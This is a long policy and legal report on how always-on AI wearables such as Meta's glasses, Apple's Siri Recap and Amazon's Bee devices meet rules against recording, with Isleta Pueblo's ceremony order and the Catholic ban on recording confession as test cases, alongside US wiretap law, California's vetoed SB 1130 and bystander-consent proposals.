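# How always-on AI assistants should detect and respect local rules against recording

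## The devices and the rules they meet

An ambient assistant is an AI system that takes in sound or images continuously, or at short intervals, without being asked each time. Earlier voice assistants in smart speakers waited for a spoken "wake word" before acting on what their microphones picked up. Ambient assistants run through the day on a wrist, a collar or a pair of glasses, and the user can ask in the evening what somebody said at lunch. The user is the person who wears, owns or has switched on the device. Anyone else within range is a bystander, and bystanders usually have not agreed to any of this.

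Most places have no rule about always-on AI assistants, but some have strict rules against recording that are older than the devices. A Pueblo in New Mexico forbids everyone to photograph or even sketch its ceremonies, the Catholic Church punishes people who record a confession, and many courts keep cameras out while letting the public take notes. This report calls these restricted settings, meaning places, events or conversations where a community or an authority forbids recording. A tourist has to lift a camera to use it, and at that moment the tourist may remember the rule or someone may point to the sign. A device that runs all day offers no such moment. Some people therefore propose that the assistant itself should detect the rule and stop, but there is a dispute about who should decide that it must. Some would leave the choice to the wearer and existing law, while others would ask everyone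 within range, follow the norms of the setting, let the community decide, or keep the devices out altogether. All of these positions depend on what the devices do with sound and images and on what the rules forbid, and the word "recording" doesn't describe either precisely.

### The devices in late 2026

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses carry a camera, microphones and an AI model, but *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the versions on sale film only when the wearer presses a button on the arm or says a phrase. A small recording light then blinks to alert bystanders. The article also relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that wearers could later ask the AI about what they had seen or heard. Meta would not store the raw footage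 and sound, and wearers could not retrieve them. To answer questions about past events, the system would therefore have to keep something derived from the recordings, such as a written description, an index or a list of extracted facts. Executives have discussed leaving the light off while these features run. The plans may change, and Meta does not comment on internal prototypes.

Amazon sells its ambient assistants under the name Bee, after a company it bought, and announced two new ones on 15 October 2026. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, describes the Bee Frontier as a soft band worn on the wrist or clothes and the Bee Eclipse as a device that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, and gives the battery life as up to 21 days. The Frontier went on sale immediately, but the Eclipse had no release date. According to the Reuters account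 published by BNN Bloomberg as *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices* (2026), the devices are meant to listen to and record the user's day and draw calendar reminders and other advice from it. Amazon tells customers that they can delete transcripts and summaries of their conversations at any time, so both exist until someone deletes them. The Bee team says it wants to make an AI that fits "into every part of your life", which, taken literally, includes time spent in church.

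Apple's version runs on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, dates the first developer beta to 3 November 2026 and points out that Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue. Both features are off by default, and the wearer can schedule Recap by time or place ("only at work", for instance). Apple does not offer either feature to anyone under 18 and is not releasing them in China or, at first, in the European Union.

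Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, found that his watch captured conversations he had no part in. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, quotes an example in which the watch summarised a barista's talk with other customers while Cox sat typing in the corner of a café. The summary included their holiday plans and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details.

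That is one reporter's experience in one café and doesn't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with Recap's design. Apple says that Recap favours the conversation most audible to the wearer and that it will summarise a lecturer in an otherwise quiet room, a description that also fits a priest speaking in a quiet confessional rather well. Victoria Song of *The Verge*, whom Tangermann also quotes, traced part of the problem to Apple's decision, made for privacy, not to train the feature on the wearer's voice, which makes it hard for the software to detect when the wearer is in a conversation. Her watch summarised TikTok videos as though they were events in her life.

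Сизов (2026), in *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку*, a Ukrainian report on the risks of the new devices, adds to these three companies the start-ups Plaud and Pocket, which make card-sized note-takers, and Friend, which makes an AI necklace. Meeting notetakers, programs that join a video call and write it up, have been around longer and have already drawn lawsuits. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, list them, along with voice agents and built-in assistants, among the targets of American wiretap claims. At home, Amazon has put its assistant Alexa+ into Samsung televisions and voice commands into Bosch coffee makers. A household device rarely travels to a ceremony, but it may well be in the room when a priest visits the sick and hears a confession at the bedside.

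### What "recording" runs together

Follow one sentence through Siri Recap. A woman in a café tells a friend that her brother has left his wife, and a stranger two seats away is wearing the watch. A model on the watch's chip, always on while the feature is active, picks out speech from other noise. This is sensing, the least that any ambient assistant does. The rest of the path comes from Apple's own description:

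1. *Buffering.* The sound enters a sealed compartment of the chip, which neither the operating system nor Apple can read.
2. *Transcription.* The watch encrypts the sound and passes it to the paired iPhone, which turns it into text inside a similar compartment. The phone then condenses the text to less than half its length, dropping filler, repetition and signs of tone.
3. *Upload.* The phone sends the condensed text, with some information about the context, to Apple's servers for AI models.
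4. *Summary.* A model there writes a short note and sends it back, and the servers keep nothing.
5. *Storage.* The note sits in the wearer's Siri app. The wearer can have notes delete themselves after a period of up to seven days, or save them.
6. *Sharing.* The wearer can export the note to other apps, and from there to anyone.

By the end, the audio is gone, but a note remains that somebody's brother has left his wife. The note may include the brother's name, because Apple removes speaker labels but acknowledges that names spoken in the conversation may remain in the summary.

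Apple says no recording exists, and by its description there is no sound file. It also says Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", but a few paragraphs later it describes how the phone condenses "the original transcript". The two statements are consistent only if "produce" means "give to the user". Live Rewind does give the user a transcript, sometimes word for word. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Live Rewind also plays a chime, even on a silenced watch.

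Other products add stages that Apple's design leaves out, such as human review and training. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Meta's users share photos or video with its AI, contractors may look at the material to improve the product. A lawsuit alleges that workers in Kenya watched people undressing and having sex. According to the law firm MoFo's summary of the suit against the notetaker Otter, the plaintiffs object that the company used meeting participants' conversations to train its speech recognition.

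Capture, the first stage of this chain, usually means taking in sound or images, whether or not the device keeps them. Rules against "recording" apply at different later stages because those stages do different harm. Glenn Fleishman opens Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) with the handwritten signs at his gym. They forbid live streaming but let people film their own exercises, for themselves or a coach, if they take care to keep others out of the shot. The gym therefore bans one kind of sharing but tolerates storage. A court that allows notebooks and bans cameras prohibits the making of images and sound, but permits a written summary, even one that goes straight into the newspaper.

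The companies' assurances mostly concern what happens after a recording is made, including who can read the data, how long it is kept, and whether a stranger will look at it. These measures do protect against a leak or a subpoena, but they don't satisfy a rule that forbids making the recording in the first place.

### A Pueblo's order

Isleta is one of New Mexico's Pueblos, which are self-governing Native American communities with their own laws. The Pueblo of Isleta's *Prohibition on Photography/Recording During Traditional Dances/Ceremonies* (2025), issued as Executive Order 2025-04, prohibits photographing, filming, sketching, painting "or engaging in other recording activity" of the Pueblo's traditional ceremonies, dances and cultural activities, wherever they take place. It also prohibits sharing the result by any means, including social media, text message and email. The Pueblo will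 ask anyone it finds making, sharing or possessing such a recording to delete it or turn it over. They will also face any penalties under Pueblo law, which may include trespass claims, criminal prosecution, fines and, for employees, personnel action.

The ban on sketching and painting is surprising, because a privacy law would be unlikely to mention them when a drawing of a dancer need not identify anybody. The ban makes sense if the Pueblo is protecting the ceremony itself and the offence is taking away a likeness of it. The order describes "irrevocable" harm to the Pueblo's traditions and customs, and does not mention the embarrassment or exposure of individuals. A dancer's consent therefore might not excuse a violation, and the order contains no exception for it.

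The 2025 order builds on Tribal Council Resolution 2011-041, which replaced a 2006 resolution. The Pueblo of Isleta quotes the 2011 resolution's central clause: neither members nor non-members may photograph or record during ceremonial and traditional events, on or off the premises of certain restricted sites, "including air space". The Village Plaza is one of these sites. The mention of air space presumably refers to drones, and "off premises" would cover someone using a long lens from across the road. The 2011 clause is tied to a list of sites, but the 2025 order is not, so on its wording the prohibition also applies to a traditional dance at a festival in another city.

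The order also specifies that people will be notified of it through the Pueblo's website, social media, and text-messaging system, and through notices in public places, all of which are for human readers.

### The ban on recording confession

Catholic priests are absolutely forbidden to reveal what a person confessing sins, the penitent, tells them. The Church calls this secrecy the seal. A recording can expose a confession even when the priest keeps the seal, and the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Decree regarding the excommunication of those who divulge confessions* (1988) was meant to close that gap. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger signed the decree as head of the Congregation, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine. It applies to anyone who records, "by means of any technical device", what the priest or the penitent says, and to anyone who spreads it through the media. It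 covers simulated confessions as well as real ones, so it applies to a journalist who records a priest's response to invented sins. It also applies to people who record their own confessions. The penalty was excommunication *latae sententiae*, which the offender incurs automatically by committing the act, without a trial or sentence.

It is not entirely clear whether that penalty still applies. According to the Dicastery for Legislative Texts' *Penal Sanctions in the Church* (2023), Pope Francis promulgated a new version of Book VI, the penal part of the Church's code of law, on 23 May 2021 and abrogated the old one. The offence is now in canon 1386 §3 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, which describes the act in nearly the same words as the 1988 text but sets a different penalty. The offender "is to be punished according to the gravity of the offence", and a cleric may lose the clerical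 state. Automatic excommunication is not mentioned there, but §1 of the same canon imposes it on a confessor who directly breaks the seal, which suggests that the drafters left it out of §3 deliberately.

Before this change, the Vatican's *Substantive Norms* of 2010, which govern the gravest offences, already prescribed punishment according to gravity for recording a confession, citing the 1988 decree in a footnote. The stronger reading is that the code now covers the whole offence and sets its own penalty, replacing the automatic one. On that reading, a person who records a confession today commits a grave offence, and some authority has to judge how grave it is. A defender of the automatic penalty could reply that the decree and the graded penalty apparently coexisted for eleven years, and that the new canon does not repeal the decree by name.

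By contrast, the Catholic bishop of Springfield, Illinois, quotes the 1988 decree and gives its penalty as current in his July 2025 column, *Recording a confession and other things that incur automatic excommunication*. He cites canon 1386 by its new number when discussing priests who break the seal, but doesn't mention its third paragraph, which now sets a separate penalty for recording. The penalty he gives for recording is therefore probably out of date.

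Its practical advice has aged better. The bishop warns that priests and penitents may not realise that their smart phones, smart watches or AI glasses are listening, and advises both to leave these devices outside the confessional. He considers innocent recording as well as malicious recording. A penitent might want to hear the priest's advice again and not know that the Church forbids recording it.

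### The two rules as fields for a machine

To obey a rule, a device needs it in a form that software can check. The natural form is a record with fields, like a database entry. The table below shows the two rules written this way, and its last column marks what a camera, a microphone or a position sensor could contribute.

| Field | Isleta ceremonies | Confession | Could a sensor observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
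| Whom it binds | Members and non-members | Any person | No need: the answer is always "this user" |
| Forbidden act | Photographing, filming, sketching, painting, other recording; sharing | Recording by any technical device; spreading through the media | The device's own acts, yes; what the user does with a copy elsewhere, no |
| Protected thing | Traditional ceremonies, dances and cultural activities | What priest or penitent says in a sacramental confession, real or simulated | Outward signs only; its status, never |
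| Where | Anywhere; the 2011 sites also off premises and in the air | Anywhere | Position, yes, but position does not settle the matter |
| When | Whenever the activity takes place | Whenever a confession takes place | The time, yes; whether the event has begun, only by signs |
| Whose authority | Governor and Tribal Council of the Pueblo | Holy See | Never |
| Remedy | Delete or turn over; penalties under Pueblo law | Punishment according to gravity | Never |

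The first row is unexpectedly easy. No sensor can tell a tribal member from a visitor or a Catholic from a Methodist, and a rule that exempted members would be very hard to automate. Neither of these does. (The Church's sanctions have a limit of their own, since canon 1311, in the Holy See Press Office's *New Book VI of the Code of Canon Law* (2021), claims the right to punish only "Christ's faithful". But that limits the penalty, and a device deciding whether to stop does not need to work it out.)

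A device cannot reliably tell from its location alone whether recording is forbidden. If a manufacturer sets its glasses to switch off inside a mapped boundary around the Village Plaza, they will make a needless stop on an ordinary weekday, when there is no ceremony and recording is allowed. On a feast day, they will keep recording for a visitor who watches from outside the boundary, which is a missed stop. They will also keep recording when the dance is performed at the out-of-town festival. Location is even less reliable for detecting confession, because a priest can hear one on a park bench or in a hospital ward, and most of what people say inside a church is not confession.

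Of all the rows, a sensor comes closest to filling in the one for the protected thing, but it still fails. A device can see and hear drums, regalia and a gathered crowd. But whether the dance is a traditional one of the Pueblo or a rehearsal of something else depends on how the community regards it, which the device can't see. The confession ban is somewhat easier to apply because it also covers simulated confessions, so the device need not distinguish a sacrament from a pretence. It would still have to distinguish a confession from an ordinary talk with the same priest in the same room, which canon 1386 §3 doesn't cover. And because a device must already be sensing to pick up any sign at all, it could never rely on its own sensors to comply with a rule that prohibited sensing itself.

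Somebody has to supply information about a rule's authority and remedy and keep it current, because the device cannot observe either. A camera can read a sign on a gate, but the image does not show whether the person who put it there had the right to. In the confession case, a company that filled in the remedy field from a diocesan website in 2025 would have entered the outdated penalty of 1988. This error would not affect the assistant's decision to stop recording, since the forbidden act has hardly changed, but it would matter if the assistant told a penitent that he had just been excommunicated.

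The deletion part of Isleta's remedy works well enough for software. Apple says that deleting a recap removes it from all the wearer's synced devices, though a copy exported to a notes app is a separate file. Turning a recording over is harder because there may be no recording left. If a device deletes its audio within seconds, the wearer can hand over only the summary, and the Pueblo cannot check what audio the summary was based on.

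### Whether a summary breaks the rules

According to Сизов, it is largely untested in civil law whether using software that extracts the meaning of speech but never stores the sound counts as unlawful interception. But the two community rules can at least be read closely.

At Isleta, the super-sensing glasses would take a photo every few seconds. The order prohibits photographing, so on a plain reading the glasses would break it even if they discarded each photo a moment later.

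Siri Recap is a harder case because it takes no pictures and the order does not mention sound. It would have to fall under "other recording activity". The order's ban on sketching supports including it. A sketch is a selective rendering of a scene rather than a direct capture, and a machine's written account of what an elder said at a ceremony is a similar rendering in words. However, the order lists drawing and painting but not writing, and it would be odd if a visitor committed an offence by describing the day in a letter home. Apple compares a recap to notes jotted down after a conversation, which is fair if the wearer was listening but less apt when the recap includes things the wearer never heard, as happened to Cox. The sketch seems the closer analogy, but that is for the Pueblo to decide. The Pueblo of Isleta's law code makes Isleta custom applicable law, and that custom may well cover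 letters home.

The wording of the canon against recording confession seems to exclude Recap, although its purpose suggests that Recap should be covered. The canon punishes a recording "of what is said". Under canon law, penal provisions are read narrowly, and a recording in the narrow sense reproduces the words. Live Rewind comes near to that when it displays the last 15 seconds verbatim. Recap does not, or does so only briefly, while the phone holds a full transcript that nobody can open. A canonist could reasonably conclude that a penitent who forgot to switch off Recap has committed no offence under §3.

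Few priests would find this reassuring, because Apple designed the condensing step to discard tone and filler and keep the topics, which in a confession are the sins. Recap deliberately omits some things, including financial data, identity numbers and language that promotes self-harm, but Apple's list doesn't include what people tell a priest. For such conversations, Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you". In his column, the Springfield bishop makes the simpler request that people leave the watch outside the door. This works whatever "recording" means, provided they remember they are wearing one.

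## The case for leaving it to the wearer and existing law

The bishop's advice makes the person wearing the watch responsible, and many technology companies and free-market policy groups think that should be the general rule. They see a recorder as a tool, like a notebook or a phone, and hold its user responsible for what they do with it. The law already punishes people who eavesdrop on private conversations, film strangers undressing, or stay on private land after the owner tells them to leave. Supporters of this view therefore think the device should do what its owner asks, and that the courts can deal with owners who break the law.

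The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, set out this view in October. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, calls new rules for the glasses premature because all 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many from the 1960s. Someone who wants to film strangers could livestream from a phone all day with no warning light. New York's courts bar smart glasses, but they also ban taking photos and video with phones, so the old rule extends to the new device without much trouble. Ambrose does want lawmakers to act against accessories that hide the recording light, much as they already ban radar jammers and licence-plate covers that defeat toll cameras. ITIF also favours a general federal privacy law.

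Meta also places responsibility on the wearer. LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators' Eyes* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that under the terms of service "users are responsible for complying with all applicable laws". A business coalition led by TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, argued to California's legislators that liability should fall on the wearer. Its reasoning, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), was that the maker of an action camera has no practical ability to control where a buyer uses it. That is true of an action camera but less true of an ambient assistant, whose maker often runs the model that processes the sound and can change the device's behaviour with an update.

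### Why its holders don't want the device to decide

The public has good reason to record some of the people with the most reason to forbid it, such as police officers. If glasses switched off whenever someone in charge of a place sent a signal, an officer could send it too. Even legislators who want tighter rules accept that some of this recording should be allowed. California's bill stated that filming a police officer in a public place was not in itself an offence. Louisiana's, as LexisNexis describes it, exempted lawful recordings of police, recordings of officials at work in public, and recordings made to preserve evidence. The state's press association still opposed it as a threat to newsgathering. Glasses would have to apply exceptions like these on the spot, whereas a judge can hear both sides first.

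The other strong argument for this view is that wearable assistants can help disabled people. Smart glasses can read a menu to a blind person and show captions to a deaf one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* cites a study in which older adults with cognitive impairment were generally positive about the glasses as a memory aid. But they ranked audio reminders highest, and a reminder to take a pill doesn't require a record of anyone else's speech.

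American disability law partly supports the argument. In *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, a guide for employers and clinics, Jodka explains that an employer who refuses assistive glasses without looking at the individual case has probably broken the law, and that businesses open to the public must make reasonable changes to a blanket no-recording rule. Religious organisations are exempt from the rules for public businesses, so a parish could refuse. But Jodka recommends allowing the glasses on conditions: camera off, certain rooms only, transcripts stored locally and then deleted. These recommendations are an argument against an assistant that shuts down completely, but a much weaker one against an assistant that keeps the captions running and saves nothing.

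Another objection is that people should control the devices they own. When Meta announced in July 2026 that its glasses would disable the camera if someone had tampered with the recording light, PhoneArena presented this as a threat to customers who "act like you own the hardware". Once a company can switch off cameras for good reasons, governments and other powerful groups can press it to do so for bad ones. Yet Ambrose cites the tampering check with approval, and Meta built it, so in practice those who would leave recording to the wearer and existing law accept that a device may sometimes block what its owner wants to do. So far, they have accepted a block that depends on the state of the device's own parts, which is much easier to check than whether a dance is sacred.

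### One party, all parties, and the expectation of privacy

The federal Wiretap Act forbids people to intercept conversations intentionally, but allows recording if one party consents. Jodka explains that a wearer usually meets that standard by taking part in the conversation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the exception doesn't cover a person who records in order to commit a tort (a civil wrong).

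States can be stricter. Jodka lists thirteen that require the consent of all parties, including California, Florida and Illinois, but warns lawyers not to rely on the number. Connecticut, for example, requires everyone's consent for phone calls but only one party's for in-person conversations, and Oregon does the reverse. Purdue Global Law School lists such mixed states separately and counts eleven that require all-party consent.

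One-party consent does not cover a conversation the wearer isn't part of. When Cox's watch summarised the barista's chat with other customers, no party to that chat had agreed. Whether this was lawful depends on whether the speakers had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That idea comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. Justice Harlan's concurring opinion set out the test that courts still use: the person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to call that expectation reasonable. *Katz* concerned police searches, but legislators have since written similar language into statutes that bind everyone. California's eavesdropping law protects "confidential" communications and excludes anything said at a public gathering, or wherever the speakers should expect someone to overhear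 them. That exclusion probably applies to people talking across a café counter.

The law protects images less than speech. Most wiretap statutes don't cover silent video, so Jodka calls the presence of audio the most important practical point in the analysis. Voyeurism laws cover places such as changing rooms and toilets, but according to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*, filming in public and in many semi-public spaces generally falls outside privacy law. In its analysis, the California committee draws on the law professor Daniel Solove to object that people in public have always relied on obscurity, meaning that others could see them but nobody was paying attention or keeping a record. An assistant that takes notes all day removes that protection without breaking any rule about secrecy.

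A person who sees a recorder and keeps talking has arguably consented. Jodka argues that this defence may be unavailable to wearers of smart glasses, because bystanders may see no recorder. Mark McCreary, a lawyer interviewed in Becher's *Smart Glasses Are the Next Big Thing in AI*, concludes that bystanders' protection is "mostly theoretical", because they rarely learn that someone has recorded them and so rarely sue.

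### What state law leaves to the Pueblo and the Church

Suppose a tourist films a dance at Isleta. Voyeurism law doesn't apply because nobody is undressing, and the dancers are not having a private conversation. If the microphone picks up an elder speaking to the tourist, the tourist has consented to the recording, and New Mexico isn't on Jodka's list of states that require every party's consent. State recording law therefore doesn't help the Pueblo. Trespass law does, since the Pueblo can make obeying its rules a condition of entry and remove people who disobey. The Pueblo can also apply its own law, but the Supreme Court held in *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978) that tribes generally cannot prosecute non-Indians, so it mostly can't carry out the order's threat of criminal charges against ordinary tourists. At a festival in another city, someone else has the power to remove people.

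The law protects confession better, because it is a conversation between two people who expect secrecy. An outsider who hides a recorder in the confessional commits a federal crime. But a penitent who records his own confession is a party to it, so the recording is legal in New Mexico. In Illinois, where the bishop of Springfield wrote his column, he may have broken both state and canon law if he recorded on purpose. American courts don't enforce canon law for the Church, so the sacrament's legal protection varies by state.

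### Whether an assistant is still a tool

The Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. The definition doesn't mention storage, so it is unclear whether software that discards the sound has intercepted anything. The nearest ruling, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), concerns a patient who complained that an AI service had analysed her phone calls to a dentist's office without her consent. An Illinois federal court found no violation of the Act, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports that the court accepted that secret listening was a real injury, close to the old tort of intrusion upon seclusion. But the court dismissed the claim because the Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and live listening, transcription and analysis were essential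 to what the provider, RingCentral, sold.

That exemption would be hard to apply to a watch in a café, because Apple doesn't provide the service by which two people at the next table talk to each other. The ruling gives little support to wearables, and the court's need for an exemption suggests that live analysis might otherwise count as interception. Purdue Global Law School found no published cases on smart glasses in the states that require everyone's consent.

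Another line of cases challenges the idea that an AI assistant is merely its user's tool. In the suit against the notetaker Otter, as Paul Hastings describes it, the plaintiffs argue that the transcriber is a third party to the meeting and not a passive instrument of the host. A federal court in California has let a similar claim go forward in *Ambriz v. Google*. Captain Compliance's *Old Wiretapping Laws, New AI Tools* summarises that case, in which people phoned companies such as Verizon and Home Depot while Google's AI transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the staff. A company that trains its models on what customers' devices hear is also hard to describe as merely supplying a tool. If courts treat the makers of ambient assistants as third parties, the wearer's consent will still be enough in a one-party state, but in an all-party state the company would need the consent of everyone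 speaking.

### The recording light

The recording light is meant to give people the warning they used to get from a raised camera. On Meta's glasses, it is a white lamp on the front of the frame. According to Meta (2026), it blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video, and it has no off switch. Meta rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical. On its second-generation glasses, Meta enlarged the lamp from 0.9 to 2 millimetres and added a sensor check that disables the camera while the light is covered.

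Some owners got around the check. Sellers offered dark stickers and hardware modifications, and Consumer Reports told the California committee that people would disable the lamp for as little as $60. Engadget's *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* reports that some modifiers had made a business of it by the time Meta responded. The July 2026 update extends the check beyond covered lamps, so the glasses also disable the camera if they detect that someone has physically tampered with the lamp or destroyed it. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services, bans accounts and takes sellers to court. These measures have probably made tampering harder, but Ambrose, writing three months later, still describes a black market in accessories that block the lamp without setting off the detector.

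For ambient assistants, tampering with the recording light is a smaller problem than the light staying off by design. Meta's white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) says that the light signals photos, videos and streams, but stays off when the camera feeds an AI feature, such as translating a menu. (The Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023 are an exception, because their hardware turns on the light for every use of the camera.) Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, and promises to protect bystanders by removing key identifying information instead. Habituation is a fair concern, but under this policy an undamaged light on an honest wearer's glasses can be off while an AI feature is using the camera at a Pueblo dance. The proposal to leave the light off in the super-sensing prototype would extend the policy from single questions to the whole day.

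### California's SB 1130

In 2026 California nearly added Senate Bill 1130, written by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, to its existing law. CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) summarises the final version. From 2028, the bill would have required every wearable recorder on sale to have a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have banned disabling the indicator and selling products meant mainly to disable it. Wearers would have needed explicit consent before recording anyone in a part of a "place of business" where that person reasonably expected privacy. Breaking the consent rule could have meant up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine.

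The Competitive Enterprise Institute complained that the bill regulated the technology rather than the harm, because the same recording made with a phone would not have broken its consent rule. TechNet's coalition asked what would happen to a patient who films a family card game in a waiting room and catches another patient in the background.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). In his veto message, he objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and that it duplicated existing protections, but he conceded that invasive uses "demand a legislative response" (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). His office would not say whether he would sign a narrower bill. The legislature had passed the bill on 31 August, at the end of its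 two-year session, so Reyes or someone else would have to introduce a new one.

Newsom was right about duplication for speech, since secretly recording a confidential conversation in a doctor's office is already a crime in California. His argument is weaker for images, because the state's hidden-camera offence requires a concealed camera, a person at least partly undressed and an intent to view their body. Consumer Reports doubted that glasses worn openly count as concealed. It cited a woman who noticed during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they were off, but the client had no way to check.

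The breadth that Newsom disliked would also have made the bill useful against ambient assistants, since a bill confined to glasses would miss Siri Recap. Even the broad version would have done little for the two test cases, the plaza and the confessional. The consent rule would not have applied, because neither place is an office or a shop. The indicator requirement would have applied, so a priest who heard a chime could at least have asked about it.

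Louisiana passed a law in 2026 that, as Sataua describes it, requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking to when they record or transcribe, with certain exceptions. The law leaves the duty with the wearer, as ITIF would prefer. It also covers transcription, which settles for one state a question that federal law leaves open.

### A visitor who doesn't know the rule

All of this law assumes that the wearer knows, or could easily find out, that recording is wrong in a given place. Suppose a visitor to Isleta on a feast day is wearing a watch that has been recording since breakfast. She has missed the Pueblo's notices but would obey them if she saw them. Meta advised owners of its first glasses to stop recording if anyone objects and to "turn off your glasses" in places of worship. That advice would help her at a church, but she may not recognize a village plaza as a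 place of worship, and people won't object to a recording they can't detect.

A defender of this approach can reply that communities have always had to tell visitors their rules. A sign or a word at the gate takes little effort and works for phones, and no software has to interpret anyone's religion. Most honest visitors would probably comply. But this visitor might hear "no photography", put her phone away and not think of the watch, because as far as she knows she isn't photographing anything.

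A better reply is to let the device help the wearer. ITIF itself suggested in a 2021 article for Morning Consult that future glasses might use geofences, or mapped boundaries, to limit recording in certain spaces. A milder version would only remind the wearer that the Pueblo forbids recording there and ask whether she wants to switch off. The decision would remain hers, which is consistent with treating the recorder as a tool. But a reminder would not stop a visitor who chose to keep recording. The Pueblo could remove her and demand the recording, but only after it had been made, and the Pueblo describes that kind of harm in its order as irrevocable.

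## The case for asking everyone who is recorded

A reminder on the visitor's watch would alert her, but the dancers in front of her still wouldn't know about the recording. Some privacy scholars see this as the main flaw in leaving the choice to the wearer. Only the wearer chose the device and gets the notes, even though it records other people's words too. These scholars think a device should record people only if they know about it and have agreed.

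Marketplace's *What it's like to be in a relationship where wearable AI records* (2025) describes a couple in suburban Sacramento, both software engineers, who each own a Limitless pendant, a small microphone that records and transcribes conversation. They turn the pendants on when the working day ends and leave them on during arguments. One of them, Ikeda, thinks people most need to see the unflattering things they say "in a moment of weakness". Their recording is hard to object to because they both know about it and both use the result. Supporters of universal consent want everyone within range of a device to be in a similar position.

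People who would benefit from the devices can hold this view too. *Accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023) is by someone whose disability can make typing painful. They expected such a pendant to be life-changing but still had serious doubts about a product that records everything around it.

### Privacy frictions

The fullest legal proposal comes from Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver. *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* (2024) starts from the fact that privacy notices address the customer. The buyer of a pendant ticks a box in a phone app, which the person across the table never sees, and the pendant usually has no screen. Takhshid would therefore require makers to build in "privacy frictions", tangible steps that a reasonable bystander would notice and that give them a chance to object.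 She doesn't prescribe a method, because what works will differ between a necklace and a pair of glasses. An early example is a 2009 federal bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound.

Takhshid's proposal is less demanding than it seems, because bystanders don't have to say yes. Once the device has given a proper warning, the law would presume that a bystander consents unless he objects. She compares this with the terms sealed inside a product's box, which a buyer may accept by not returning the product. She acknowledges that contract scholars call that kind of assent a legal fiction, but argues that the chance to object makes the presumption acceptable. This seems right for two friends in a café, but less so for an employee whose manager is wearing the glasses.

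She also defines a bystander narrowly, as someone the device is interacting with or gathering information about, and leaves out people who merely happen to be present. That distinction is sensible for a camera but hard to apply to an ambient assistant, which isn't pointed at anyone in particular. Cox's watch gathered information about customers when it wrote up their holiday plans, even though nobody had aimed it at them.

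Takhshid doesn't think recording lights are enough, because bystanders can't always see them and blind bystanders never can. She is also wary of the legal scholar Ryan Calo's suggestion that people's experience of a product can itself serve as a warning, since many households can't afford these devices and so won't learn to recognise them. She thought a feature that a start-up called Rewind had suggested in a video could be an effective friction. It would store only the voices of the user and of people who had agreed aloud.

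### What happened to Consent Mode

Rewind became Limitless and turned its idea into a feature called Consent Mode. According to a report by *The Verge*, reproduced in The Verge Today's *Limitless ai pendant wearable meetings*, the feature was meant to stop the $99 pendant from recording anyone with an unfamiliar voice until they agreed aloud. But Consent Mode was off by default. In Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, Irina Raicu, the university's director of internet ethics, calls this default "a troubling signal about respect for privacy". Her complaint is fair, because the people whom Consent Mode protected couldn't switch it on, and a wearer considerate enough to do so would probably have asked them anyway.

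The company's help pages later put the duty on the wearer. An early page, Liou's *How should I tell people that the Pendant is recording?*, only recommended introducing the pendant to new people. Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* is much stricter. Wearers must tell everyone they want to record and get their agreement, and may not rely on the light to do this. If anyone refuses, the wearer must switch the pendant off at once. If it has picked up a conversation between other people, the wearer must get their consent afterwards or delete the audio, a rule that would have covered the café.

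The same page advises wearers to "lower your own status" when they ask, for instance by blaming a terrible memory, because people respond better to that than to talk of superhuman powers. It also tells them not to leave the pendant recording all the time. This is surprising, because the device has a 100-hour battery and the company's founder wanted people to have it with them always.

A person who agrees to be recorded may not know what they have agreed to. The suggested request mentions a transcript and a summary, but Liou's *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant* tells bystanders that Limitless may also use the material to train AI models, including those of its affiliates, and that the app may help the wearer recognise the same speaker across recordings. Bystanders with concerns should first contact the person who recorded them.

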